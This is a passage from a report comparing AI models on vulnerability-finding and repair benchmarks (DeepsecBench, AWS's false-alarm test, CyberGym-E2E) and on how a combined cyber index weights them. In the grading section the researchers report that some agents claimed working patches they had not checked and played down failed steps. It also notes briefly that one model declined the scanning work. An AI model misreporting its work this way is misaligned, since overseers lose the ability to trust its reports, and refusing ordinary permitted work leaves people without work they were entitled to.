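Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and reports the cost per task, whereas Vercel reports the cost of scanning all 50 files. Vercel's July results are therefore examples of what a test of this design produces, but they are not DeepsecBench-AA scores.

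### Recall, precision and the formula

Recall is the share of the known flaws that a model found, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. Suppose the invoicing program has ten known flaws and a model reports five problems, four of them real and on the list. Its recall is 40% and its precision is 80%. Neither number is very informative alone, because a model could get perfect recall by calling every line of code dangerous, or perfect precision by reporting only the most obvious flaw.

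Vercel combines them into one score, where P is precision and R is recall:

Score = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

This is an F2 score, a weighted harmonic mean that gives recall a weight of four-fifths and precision one-fifth. Ubl and Dodds nevertheless describe it as weighting recall twice as much as precision, which is the conventional description.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first, at its extra-high reasoning setting. It found 71 of the 231 flaws, so R = 71/231 = 0.3074, and its precision was 0.963. The top of the fraction is 5 × 0.963 × 0.3074 = 1.4799, and the bottom is 4 × 0.963 + 0.3074 = 4.1594. Dividing the top by the bottom and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 35.58.

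When recall is this low, precision hardly affects the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at medium effort, found 57 flaws with a precision of 70.5% and scored 28.36. With no false alarms, it would have scored about 29.05. Finding two more listed flaws at the same precision would have raised the score more, to 29.27.

If all of a model's real findings are on the list, the score equals 100 × 5T / (5T + 4M + F), where T is the number of flaws found, M the number missed and F the number of false alarms. One missed flaw so counts as much as four false alarms. Claude Opus 5 missed 174 flaws, which adds 696 to the denominator, while its false alarms add about 24. Even if half of its reports had been wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have come first, with 33.30.

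### What the models found, and at what price

Ubl and Dodds published 25 runs, without Claude Fable 5, which declined the work. These are some of them:

| Model and effort | Score | Known flaws found (of 231) | Precision | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 35.58 | 71 | 96.3% | $55.98 | 3 h 39 min |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 32.57 | 65 | 88.0% | $127.93 | 2 h 34 min |
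| Claude Opus 5, medium | 28.36 | 57 | 70.5% | $31.96 | 47 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 25.10 | 49 | 94.3% | $17.95 | 31 min |
| Kimi K3, high | 17.56 | 34 | 77.1% | $12.38 | 1 h 59 min |
| Grok 4.5, medium | 16.54 | 32 | 73.3% | $11.04 | 1 h 37 min |
| Grok 4.5, high | 15.58 | 30 | 77.8% | $5.60 | 1 h 24 min |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, medium | 11.56 | 22 | 80.0% | $10.74 | 26 min |
| GLM-5.2, medium | 10.46 | 20 | 62.5% | $11.09 | 1 h 3 min |
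| GLM-5.2, high | 9.90 | 19 | 53.8% | $51.84 | 2 h 30 min |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 8.99 | 17 | 77.3% | $5.33 | 22 min |

The best of the 25 runs found 30.7% of the known flaws, and 20 runs found fewer than 20%. Fixing everything the best run reported would still have left more than two-thirds of the known flaws in place. These figures are from July, and stronger models have come out since.

The leading models found more known flaws at higher effort settings, but each additional flaw cost more to find. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 37 cents per known flaw at medium effort. At extra high, it found 22 more for another $38, or about $1.73 each. Claude Opus 5 found only eight more at maximum effort than at medium, at roughly $12 each, which is still very little if one of them would have exposed a customer database.

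Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got half the top score for a little over a fifth of the cost. Ubl and Dodds suggest scanning often with a cheap model and auditing occasionally with an expensive one. That makes sense if the two models find different flaws. If GPT-5.6 Sol also finds everything Kimi K3 does, the cheap scans only find those flaws sooner. Vercel's table gives only totals for each model, so a buyer can't tell how much the findings overlap.

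Four models scored lower at the higher of their two effort settings: Grok 4.5, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. For three of them, the higher setting was also cheaper and faster. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost half as much at high effort as at medium, so it probably did less work, perhaps because it reasoned for longer at each step but opened fewer files. The exception was GLM-5.2, which cost nearly five times as much at high effort, took more than twice as long and found one fewer flaw.

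Some of these reversals may be chance. Grok 4.5's two settings differ by two flaws and GLM-5.2's by only one, and a median of three runs can easily shift by that much. It makes sense for a buyer to try both settings before paying for the higher one.

### What a false alarm costs

Vercel favours recall because missed vulnerabilities go unfixed, while false positives don't make a codebase less secure. Appen, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, makes the same choice in its test of 21 models on 141 vulnerabilities. Appen's *Security Benchmark* says an undetected flaw can lead to a breach, while a false positive adds a ticket to a backlog. Appen still reports precision because it regards verbosity as a real failure.

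Comparing the errors one at a time favours Vercel. If an engineer needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, four of them take two hours, and few companies would leave a serious flaw in place to save two hours. By that reckoning, the formula's four-to-one weighting even penalises false alarms slightly too heavily.

Claude Opus 5's precision at medium effort implies at least 24 or so false alarms in 50 files, compared with about three for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high. Ubl and Dodds say that a production codebase can be around 100 times larger. At the same rates, the Claude scan would produce about 2,400 false alarms and the GPT scan about 300. If each takes half an hour to check, that is 1,200 wasted hours for Claude and 150 for GPT. The GPT scan would cost about $2,400 more to run but save roughly a thousand hours of an engineer's time. These totals are likely too high, because entry-point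 files probably attract more reports than the rest of a codebase, but the ratio between them matters more, and the score barely reflects it.

False alarms can also lead to missed flaws, which is a more direct problem for Vercel's argument. AWS's *The state of AI for security* warns that too many false alarms lead teams to distrust the findings that matter. A real vulnerability in a report that nobody reads stays in the code, just as if the model had missed it. Similarly, *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, from the security consultancy SRLabs, says that under heavy automated reporting, software maintainers start trying to reduce the number of incoming reports instead of the underlying risk. Justin Cappos, who helped design the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, says in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*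 that AI-generated bug reports include "a lot of junk".

None of this shows how many real findings are missed because of each false alarm. That number probably depends on who receives the reports. A volunteer who maintains a software library will stop checking them much sooner than a company with a security team.

Vercel treats false alarms as a problem in its own scanner. In *Introducing deepsec*, it says that roughly 10–20% of the scanner's findings are false, and that a second agent rechecks findings to reduce false positives.

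Buyers can reasonably want different weights. In *The best model depends on who is asking*, MatterSec Labs scored 12 models on 406 tasks from the perspective of five roles in a company. The same model's score differed by up to 31 points between roles. Qwen3-Coder, for example, earned an A for a head of engineering and a D for a chief information security officer. DeepsecBench readers can adjust for their own priorities by looking at recall and precision separately.

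### AWS's test of safe code that looks dangerous

AWS's Deception Benchmark measures false alarms directly. AWS released it shortly before *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on it on 14 September. AWS sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and one of the 12 models it tested is its own Amazon Nova 2 Lite.

The benchmark contains 14,822 code samples in 16 languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. About half are vulnerable. The safe ones look vulnerable, but something blocks the attack. For example, a web page may use text from a visitor to query a database. An attacker can try SQL injection by typing database commands where the program expects a name, but the commands never run if the program passes the text to the database strictly as data. In 2,707 of the scored samples, the protection lies outside the code,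 for instance in a network rule that prevents the program from reaching the attacker's target.

AWS asked each model to classify every sample as vulnerable or safe, in a single pass and without tools. When asked directly, the models missed at most 5.2% of the real vulnerabilities, but they also flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code as vulnerable. Claude Opus 5 flagged the least safe code, at 41.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 92.5%.

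A second prompt, which AWS calls proof-of-exploit, made the models less likely to flag code as vulnerable. GPT-5.4's false positive rate fell from 81.0% to 10.1%, but it missed 33.6% of the real flaws. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy of any configuration, 79.3%, but it flagged 24.9% of the safe samples and missed 16.8% of the vulnerable ones. AWS considers error rates of 10% or lower on both measures necessary for production use, and no configuration achieved this.

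GPT-5.6 Sol had a precision of about 52% on AWS's samples when asked directly, against 96.3% on Vercel's DeepsecBench. Much of the gap arises because AWS required a verdict on every sample, whereas a model searching a codebase can leave out uncertain findings. AWS also discarded samples that models easily got right, so its safe code is far easier to mistake for vulnerable code than ordinary safe code is. An agent can also follow the data through other files to see whether something blocks the attack.

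AWS accepts that it didn't measure systems that use tools and several rounds of checking. It doubts that extra rounds will solve the problem, because no test proves that code is safe the way a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that rechecks its own verdict may therefore repeat its mistake. This concern is fair when the model rechecks the same evidence, but less convincing when an agent opens a new file and finds the protection that had seemed to be missing.

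### Depthfirst's opposite result

Depthfirst, which sells AI security agents, tests agents on whole repositories in *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026). Its private benchmark, dfbench, has 253 examples containing 910 known vulnerabilities, and the median repository has 2,169 files. The comparison includes the company's own model, dfs-large1.

Depthfirst measures precision on only 27 of the examples, because an unlisted finding may be a false alarm or a real flaw missing from the answer key. To tell the two apart, it counts only findings in files from popular projects where someone has fixed a flaw and nobody has reported another for at least nine months. Researchers and attackers tend to search around a known flaw, so the lack of new reports suggests that few flaws remain. Human researchers also reviewed unexpected findings from the first few runs, and their corrections changed the measured precision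 by less than five percentage points.

With this method, depthfirst found a tradeoff between recall and precision. Stronger models reported more and so found more of the known flaws, but many of their other findings relied on unlikely conditions or a misunderstanding of what an attacker could control. GPT-5.6 Sol kept investigating uncertain parts of the code, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas and had the higher precision. In Vercel's table, however, GPT-5.6 Sol leads on both measures, and its 96.3% precision is well above Gemini 3.6 Flash's 80.0% or 77.3%.

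One likely explanation is the number of flaws in the code. Vercel's 50 files contain more than four known flaws each, so a model that reports many flaws is often right. Depthfirst measures precision in files chosen because they probably contain only the flaws it already knows about. If Vercel's files had a tenth as many flaws, and the models found the same share of them and raised the same number of false alarms, GPT-5.6 Sol would report about seven real flaws and three false ones, for a precision of around 70%. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort would report about six real flaws and 24 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 20%. Most companies' code is presumably closer to this case than to a codebase just before a mass repair, so Vercel's figures probably overstate the precision most companies would get.

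The two companies also judge findings differently. Depthfirst's researchers trace each unexpected finding through the code and compare it with the project's documentation and security policy. Vercel has a model do this. Depthfirst notes that false findings often look plausible to someone who reads only the vulnerable code. A judge model that read only that code might accept too many of them, particularly from a strong model that writes persuasive arguments.

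### One codebase and one list

All the flaws in DeepsecBench come from one codebase, whose developers had their own habits and presumably favoured certain tools. If they forgot the same kind of ownership check in 20 places, a model that recognised the pattern would find 20 flaws. Even if the 231 flaws were unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the top recall would be about six percentage points, and the uncertainty is larger when predicting performance on other code. Vercel says that deepsec works best on applications and services and that libraries would probably need different instructions, which is a reason for library maintainers to be equally careful about relying on the benchmark.

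The list of flaws is almost certainly incomplete. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reported on research by Contrast Security, another vendor, which found little overlap between the results of AI security tools. Some of the disagreement must come from false alarms. But if two independent searches each found 50 real flaws and had only five in common, each would have found about a tenth of the flaws, and the true total would be nearer 500 than the 95 they found between them.

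If the list of 231 flaws is incomplete, a model gets less credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on it, because the finding improves its precision but not its recall. GPT-5.6 Sol's precision was already so high that finding more unlisted flaws could have raised its score by at most a tenth of a point, while one more listed flaw would have added almost half a point. If Vercel compiled the list by having people confirm findings that AI scanners proposed, models that search like those scanners would have an advantage.

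The same formula limits how much a poor judge can distort the score. The judge rules only on findings outside the list, so its mistakes affect precision, which has little effect on the score. Deciding whether a finding matches a listed flaw matters more, because that determines recall. For example, a model might report that "the billing page trusts the visitor", and a grader would have to decide whether it had found the missing ownership check.

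## How does CyberGym-E2E-AA test discovery, reproduction and repair?

In CyberGym-E2E-AA, the agent submits an input file and the test checks whether the program crashes on it, so nobody has to judge whether a written description matches a flaw on a list. The drawback is that the test covers only flaws that a crash can reveal, all of which are memory-safety errors in C and C++ projects.

### How a hidden memory error becomes a crash

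A program that displays images might open a file that lists each row as 100 pixels wide, reserve memory for 100 pixels, and copy the row in. If the row actually has 120 pixels and the code doesn't check, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. In a use-after-free error, the program releases a block of memory but keeps using it, even though another part of the program may have stored something else there.

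Either error can go unnoticed. The 20 extra pixels may overwrite data the program no longer needs, so the picture looks normal. To catch such errors, developers use sanitizers, which add checks to a program during compilation. AddressSanitizer detects access to memory outside the reserved blocks, and MemorySanitizer detects the use of memory that the program never filled. At the first error it detects, the sanitizer stops the program and reports where in the code the error happened. The checks slow the program, so developers usually leave them out of released versions.

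A sanitizer catches an error only when it occurs in the running program, so it needs an input that triggers the error. Fuzzing supplies such inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service uses both techniques on open-source projects whose developers sign up. By May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

### Building 920 tasks

A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built *CyberGym-E2E* mainly from OSS-Fuzz's records. An earlier Berkeley benchmark, *CyberGym* (2025), had 1,507 tasks in which an agent received a description of a flaw and had to produce an input that triggered it. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the agent gets no description and must also repair the flaw.

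For each flaw, the team first searched the project's history for the change that stopped the crash. It dropped about half of the flaws because the developers' note on the change was uninformative or covered unrelated work, which left about 1,400. The team then built the program from before and after the change and kept the roughly 1,200 flaws whose recorded input crashed only the earlier version. Some of the old programs ran on systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, which are too old for today's agents, so the team moved those programs to newer systems and confirmed that the crash still occurred.

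The team then had an AI agent find, build and run the tests that each project's developers had written, which show whether a patch has broken something. This worked for about 800 flaws. A human expert checked that the tests ran properly and covered the code around the flaw, and rejected 26% of the candidates. The benchmark's first version had 615 tasks from 120 projects, and the team has since expanded it to 920 tasks.

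The programs are large, with a median of 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code. Most repairs are small, so an agent spends most of its effort finding the lines to change. The median official patch changes seven lines in one file, although the largest changes 3,988 lines across 29 files.

This selection probably makes the tasks somewhat easier than ordinary security work. The team kept only projects that an AI agent had already built and tested, and a company's own software may be much harder to set up. The flaws also come from a fuzzing service, so automated testing can find most of them.

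### The four grading stages

The agent works inside the same environment in which the program is built, with the source code and a script for checking its work. Its instructions say that the code contains a vulnerability, suggest kinds of memory error to look for, and forbid using the internet. They don't say where the flaw is. The agent must submit a crashing input and a patch, which then go through up to four stages:

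1. The agent's input crashes the unpatched program.
2. The same input no longer crashes the program after the agent's patch.
3. The project's existing tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash that OSS-Fuzz originally recorded.

The stages are cumulative, so a patch that fails the tests never reaches stage 4. The agent can check its input and patch repeatedly within its budget and revise them after a failure, but it can't edit the tests. The researchers found that some agents claimed to have produced a working patch without checking it, or emphasized the steps that had worked and said little about the ones that had failed. Such claims get no credit because the grading depends on what the program does.

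An agent succeeds once it passes stage 3. Stage 4 is only diagnostic, because the instructions don't specify which flaw to find, and an old copy of a large program usually contains several. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) says that an agent that fixes a different real flaw has done nothing wrong. Cognition's test, by contrast, gives no credit for fixing other real flaws.

An agent can also fail stage 4 when it has found the recorded flaw but only partly repaired it. One mistake in the code can cause several different crashes, and a patch may stop the agent's crash but leave the recorded one. For example, the image program might copy rows in two places, and the agent might add a length check to only one of them. That patch would pass stage 3 and fail stage 4, just as a complete repair of an unrelated flaw would. Someone would have to read the patches to tell the two cases apart.

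Grading by behaviour also allows for repairs that differ from the official one. The researchers saw many successful patches that fixed the same underlying mistake elsewhere in the code, and comparing the text of the patches would have wrongly rejected most of them. However, grading by behaviour also accepts a small number of shallow patches that block the crash without correcting the underlying mistake.

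### Why a crash is not an exploit

Stage 1 requires only a crash. The sanitizer stops the program at the first bad memory access, so this stage doesn't test exploitation. To exploit the bug, an attacker would need to make the released program, which normally has no sanitizer, do something useful, such as reveal a password or run the attacker's commands. Modern operating systems have several defences against that. Berkeley RDI has a separate benchmark for exploitation, ExploitGym.

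The grading stops at the crash, so it doesn't measure how serious a flaw is. Reading one byte too many may be harmless in practice, while an overflow elsewhere in the same program might let an attacker take over the computer, but each counts as one success. A team deciding which repairs to release first would still have to work out how serious each flaw is.

A crashing input can still help an attacker, since it shows where a program is weak. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say that developers had disclosed and repaired every flaw before it was added to the benchmark.

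### What the models achieved

The team also ran a patch-only version, in which the agent receives the recorded input and the sanitizer's report and only has to write the repair. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed in each version. Every run had a limit of 90 minutes and, unless the table lists a different budget, $10.

| Model and harness | Tasks | Patch only | Stage 1: crash | Stage 2: crash stopped | Stage 3: tests pass | Stage 4: recorded crash stopped |
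|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 615 | 77.6 | 29.6 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 615 | 58.5 | 30.2 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 77.4 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 615 | 68.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 920 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
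| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no cost limit | 920 | 85.8 | 66.3 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 920 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 920 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 15.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws when it was given the crash, but completed only 19.2% of the tasks from start to finish. The researchers conclude that discovery, not repair, is the main bottleneck. About 75% of the model's runs never produced a crash, while fewer than 6% produced one but no working repair.

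Stage 1 tests discovery and reproduction together, so an agent that notices the missing length check but can't construct a file that reaches it fails in the same way as one that noticed nothing. The researchers examined 200 of Claude Opus 4.5's runs and found that some agents located the vulnerable code but couldn't trace how an input would reach it, so reproduction is part of the bottleneck. Other agents filled their working memory with long files, gave up after a few wrong guesses, or tried arbitrary inputs without learning from the results.

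In one successful run, the agent searched the code of GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, and found a function that could overflow. It then built a small malformed image to trigger the flaw and reached a crash within 23 steps.

In the paper's account of a typical successful run, the agent starts by taking keywords from a description of the vulnerability, but the published instructions for the full task include no such description. The wording may be left over from the earlier CyberGym, which did provide one. If some agents did receive descriptions, their scores would overstate how well they discover flaws.

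The 615-task results are for models from late 2025, and the 920-task results are for models from early 2026. Newer models have superseded all of these models. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the patch-only score hardly changed, while the end-to-end score under the same $10 limit roughly doubled. The comparison is approximate because the task sets differ, but most of the improvement came in the stages before repair.

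GPT-5.4 completed 97% of the tasks in which it produced a crash, compared with 87.1% when the team gave it a crash to repair. This is probably because an agent working from scratch ends up with the flaws that are easiest to find, which may also be easier to fix. The patch-only score is therefore more relevant to a security team that already has a backlog of difficult crashes.

GPT-5.4 passed stage 4 on 22.2% of the tasks, so about two-thirds of its successes left the recorded crash in place. The agent did useful work if most of those patches fixed other real flaws, but a company that ran it once would still have the original vulnerability. The researchers suggest asking agents to keep searching after the first success and to repair everything they find.

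### How much the budget matters

More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs reached the $10 limit before they finished. Without the limit, its end-to-end score rose from 19.2% to 34.1%, still far below its patch-only score, so the limit explains only part of the gap between finding flaws and repairing them.

The budget also changed the order of the models. At $2 per task, Gemini 3 Pro completed 11.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 only 2.0%. At $10 they were much closer, at 22.6% and 19.2%. The team removed the limit only for the Claude Opus models, which cost more per token, so their unlimited scores can't be compared directly with those of other developers' models. Doubling the budget from $5 to $10 barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose from 10.4% to 10.6%.

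Claude Opus 4.6 gained even more percentage points, rising from 37.9% to 62.6% without the $10 limit. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than that within the limit, which makes it better value on these tasks. Removing the limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's patch-only score by less than two points, because an agent that already has the crash seldom needs a long search.

Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 points when its time limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes, but only 1.8 from the next half hour. This fits the researchers' claim that extra time brings diminishing returns. Claude Opus 4.5, with no limit on cost, doesn't fit the claim, since it gained 9.3 points and then 10.9 from the same increases. It was probably still short of time after 90 minutes, so its score of 34.1% may understate what it could do.

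A second attempt can also help if the agent gets a summary of the failed run and an explanation of what went wrong. With no cost limit, restarting failed tasks this way raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.1% to 41.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. According to the researchers, a second attempt without this guidance usually failed because the agent repeated its mistakes. An engineer supervising an agent could give similar advice, so a score from a single unsupervised run may underestimate what the two can do together.

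### One model in two harnesses

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the tasks (about 65) in Claude Code and 5.4% (about 33) in OpenHands, another harness, with the same time and cost limits. When the agent already had the crash, it completed 77.4% in Claude Code and 68.9% in OpenHands, a smaller relative gap.

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the harnesses read code. OpenHands tended to load whole files into the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can work with at once. In a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, this quickly uses up both the context and the budget. Claude Code searched for particular words and read only the relevant parts. It also kept a running to-do list, which helped it avoid reading the same file twice.

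This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't change one feature at a time, so it can't say how much each contributed. It also tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses. GPT-5.4 ran only in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro only in Gemini CLI, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the harness. The ranking may change for a buyer who uses one harness for every model.

### Did the models remember the answers?

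All the flaws come from public projects, so a model may have seen their repairs during training. To check whether this affected the results, the team compared each model's performance on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19.4% of the tasks with older flaws and 18.8% of those with newer ones. Without a cost limit, it completed 34.2% and 34.8%. GPT-5.2 completed 21.7% of the tasks with older flaws and 13.0% of those with newer ones.

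None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that performance before and after the cutoff is indistinguishable. But there were too few newer flaws to show that memory made no difference. The percentages imply about 69 newer flaws for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2. With groups of that size, GPT-5.2's true advantage on older flaws could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 19 percentage points. Even for Claude Opus 4.5 at the $10 limit, the data can't rule out an advantage of about ten points, which would be half its score.

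The team also compared stage 3 scores, which include successes on flaws other than the recorded one. Comparing stage 4 scores would be a more direct check, because a model that remembered the recorded flaw would be more likely to pass that stage, but there would be even fewer successes to compare. Older flaws may also be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to training, such as the kind of program they occur in.

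Whatever the answer is for those models, it may not hold for newer ones such as Fable 5.2, which recalled published fixes in Endor Labs' tests. The Berkeley team has also put its dataset on GitHub, where developers can train models on it, deliberately or by accident.

The automated pipeline offers a partial remedy because the team can turn new flaws found by OSS-Fuzz into tasks. A tester could then grade each model only on flaws disclosed after that model's cutoff. But a newly released model would have few such tasks, and different models would be graded on different tasks.

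### What changes in the Artificial Analysis version

Artificial Analysis took 131 of the 920 tasks, with no more than one from any project. In the full set, about a quarter of the tasks (232) come from three projects: Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, has 92; binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, has 73; and FFmpeg, which handles audio and video, has 67. More than 50 projects supply only one task each, including curl and zlib, which much other software depends on. A model good at reading Ghostscript's code would therefore gain far more on the full set than one equally good at reading curl's.

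Taking one task per project, as the Artificial Analysis version does, fixes this and also prevents a single flaw from earning credit repeatedly. The 92 Ghostscript tasks use copies of the same program from different points in its history, and any real flaw counts as a success at stage 3, so one easy flaw that stayed in the code for years could earn credit in many of them.

The smaller set gives less precise scores. For a model that completes half of the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points with 131 tasks, but would be about three with 920 unrelated tasks. The tasks in the full set are related, so the actual difference in precision is smaller. Still, a gap of four or five points between two models on CyberGym-E2E-AA may well be due to chance.

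The new mix could also make the test easier or harder. Ghostscript and FFmpeg are huge programs with many recorded flaws, so an agent has a good chance of finding some flaw in them even if it misses the intended one. A small, well-tested library may contain only the intended flaw, but it takes much less time to read. The Berkeley percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the same model would score on the 131 tasks.

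Comparing the two sets of results also requires checking the budget, harness and pass rule in Artificial Analysis' methodology. In the Berkeley results, removing the cost limit added almost 25 points to Claude Opus 4.6's score, and changing the harness halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The pass rule could matter even more, since GPT-5.4's score would fall from 65.9% to 22.2% if passing required the agent to stop the recorded crash.

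## How are the three results combined, and what did the models score?

A weighted average is the usual way to turn several test results into one index:

Index = w₁ × CWE-Bench-AA + w₂ × DeepsecBench-AA + w₃ × CyberGym-E2E-AA

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, so a test with a weight of 0.4 supplies 40% of the index.

No source was found for how version 1 weights the three results, the number of runs per task, the harness, the limits on time and money, or any model's score or cost on the index, at launch or since. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement links to a methodology page and a live leaderboard, which are the first places for a buyer to check. The announcement's charts show results as of 25 September, so anyone comparing the latest models needs the leaderboard.

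### Equal and unequal weights

Artificial Analysis uses both equal and unequal weighting in its other indexes. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* describes an index of three coding tests that count equally, with each test score averaged over three attempts per task. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index gives four subject areas 25% each but weights the tests within each area unequally. In office work, one test counts for 15% of the index and two others for 5% each.

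The coding index and the Intelligence Index both include versions of Cognition's FrontierCode and of Terminal-Bench, which has agents work through a command line. The coding index weights the two tests equally, while the Intelligence Index gives FrontierCode one and a half times the weight of Terminal-Bench. These choices can both be valid because weights reflect a judgment about which work matters most, and that judgment can change with the purpose of the index.

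Equal weights seem most likely for the Cyber Index, since the coding index also has three tests, but this is a guess. DeepsecBench-AA could reasonably get less weight, because it covers only discovery and Vercel built the original from a single codebase. It could also get more, because it is the only one of the three that directly penalises false alarms.

A score needs a version number beside it, whatever the weights are. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September, and version 5 followed in October. If the Cyber Index changes as quickly, a model's score could rise or fall several points even though the model hasn't changed.

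### Who leads on the original tests

The results published by the tests' makers are the closest substitute for index scores. They come from different test versions, months and harnesses, so averaging them would not give a reliable Cyber Index score.

Each test has a different leader. Fable 5 came first on Collinear's leaderboard in September with 47%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first on Vercel's in July with 35.58. In the Berkeley team's results on 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 led with 65.9%. The three tests covered different sets of models, so the different leaders don't show that the tests disagree. Vercel's results leave out Fable 5, and the Berkeley runs predate both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

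GPT-5.6 Sol has the best record of the models that more than one of these sources names. It led Vercel's test and was on Collinear AI's Pareto frontier of score against cost, along with Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Fable 5 had the highest score, which puts a model on the frontier whatever it costs. The other two scored lower, so they must have cost less per run than Fable 5 to be on the frontier.

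Other models also stood out for value: Kimi K3 in Vercel's results and GPT-5.4 in Berkeley's.

These results are becoming outdated. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. None of the three led any of the original security tests in the results the tests' makers published. In the same update, the best open-weight model trailed the best model overall by 12 points, up from 3, so Kimi K3's good value in July is weak evidence for a buyer choosing in December. General ability is an imperfect guide to security work, but the live Cyber Index leaderboard very probably has a different order from any of the older tables.

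### How weights can decide a ranking

Suppose two models have the following scores. Both models and all the numbers are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical model | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | CyberGym-E2E-AA | Index with equal weights | Index with weights of 40%, 20% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 60 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| B | 45 | 32 | 55 | 44.0 | 46.4 |

Model B is ahead with equal weights, but model A is ahead if DeepsecBench-AA counts for 20% and the other two for 40% each, even though both models' results are unchanged.

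Which model ranks higher depends only on the weight of DeepsecBench-AA, because Model A leads Model B by five points on each of the other two tests and trails by 12 on this one. If w is the weight of DeepsecBench-AA, A's lead on the index is 5 × (1 − w) − 12 × w, or 5 − 17w. The models tie when w is 5/17, about 29%. Equal weighting makes w about 33%, which puts B ahead by about 0.7 points.

A company with a long queue of confirmed flaws would probably prefer model A, which is better at the two tests that include repair. A company about to audit an unexamined application would have more use for model B. Both companies need the three separate scores to work this out, because the index alone doesn't show it. A buyer who knows how the team spends its time can weight the scores to match instead of using the official weights.

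Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence, because a test affects the ranking more when models' scores on it are further apart. In Vercel's results, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by three points with each at its best setting, which would be a one-point lead on an equally weighted index. In the Berkeley results, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 22 points, which would be a lead of more than seven. If the index's own scores are similarly spread out, CyberGym-E2E-AA could largely decide the order even though it makes up only a third of the total.

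The three scores also use different units. CWE-Bench-AA and CyberGym-E2E-AA presumably report the percentage of tasks a model completes, while Vercel's score combines recall and precision. The next table shows how much one more success would be worth, assuming equal weights and that DeepsecBench-AA keeps Vercel's formula and list of 231 flaws. The margins of error are explained below.

| Test | Size | Points added to the test by one more success | Points added to the index | 95% margin of error on the test |
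|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | 120 tasks | 0.83 | 0.28 | ±8.9, for a score of 50 |
| DeepsecBench-AA | 231 flaws | about 0.47, near the top score | about 0.16 | ±6.4, near the top score |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 131 tasks | 0.76 | 0.25 | ±8.6, for a score of 50 |

Under these assumptions, one complete repair in CWE-Bench-AA counts for nearly as much as two more flaws found in DeepsecBench-AA. That seems defensible, since repairing a flaw takes more work than reporting one, but the ratio is a side effect of how many items each test contains. If Collinear doubled the number of tasks, each repair would count half as much.

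An average also lets a model make up for a serious weakness. Model A finds few flaws when it has to search unaided, but its 60 on CyberGym-E2E-AA raises its average. A geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, penalizes uneven results more. It would put B ahead by 42.9 to 39.1, a gap of 3.8 points compared with 0.7 under equal weights.

### How much of a gap is chance

A test of 131 tasks is a small sample of all the flaws that a model might be asked to find and fix. With a different 131, the same model would get a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, for a model that completes a share p of n tasks, is

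95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

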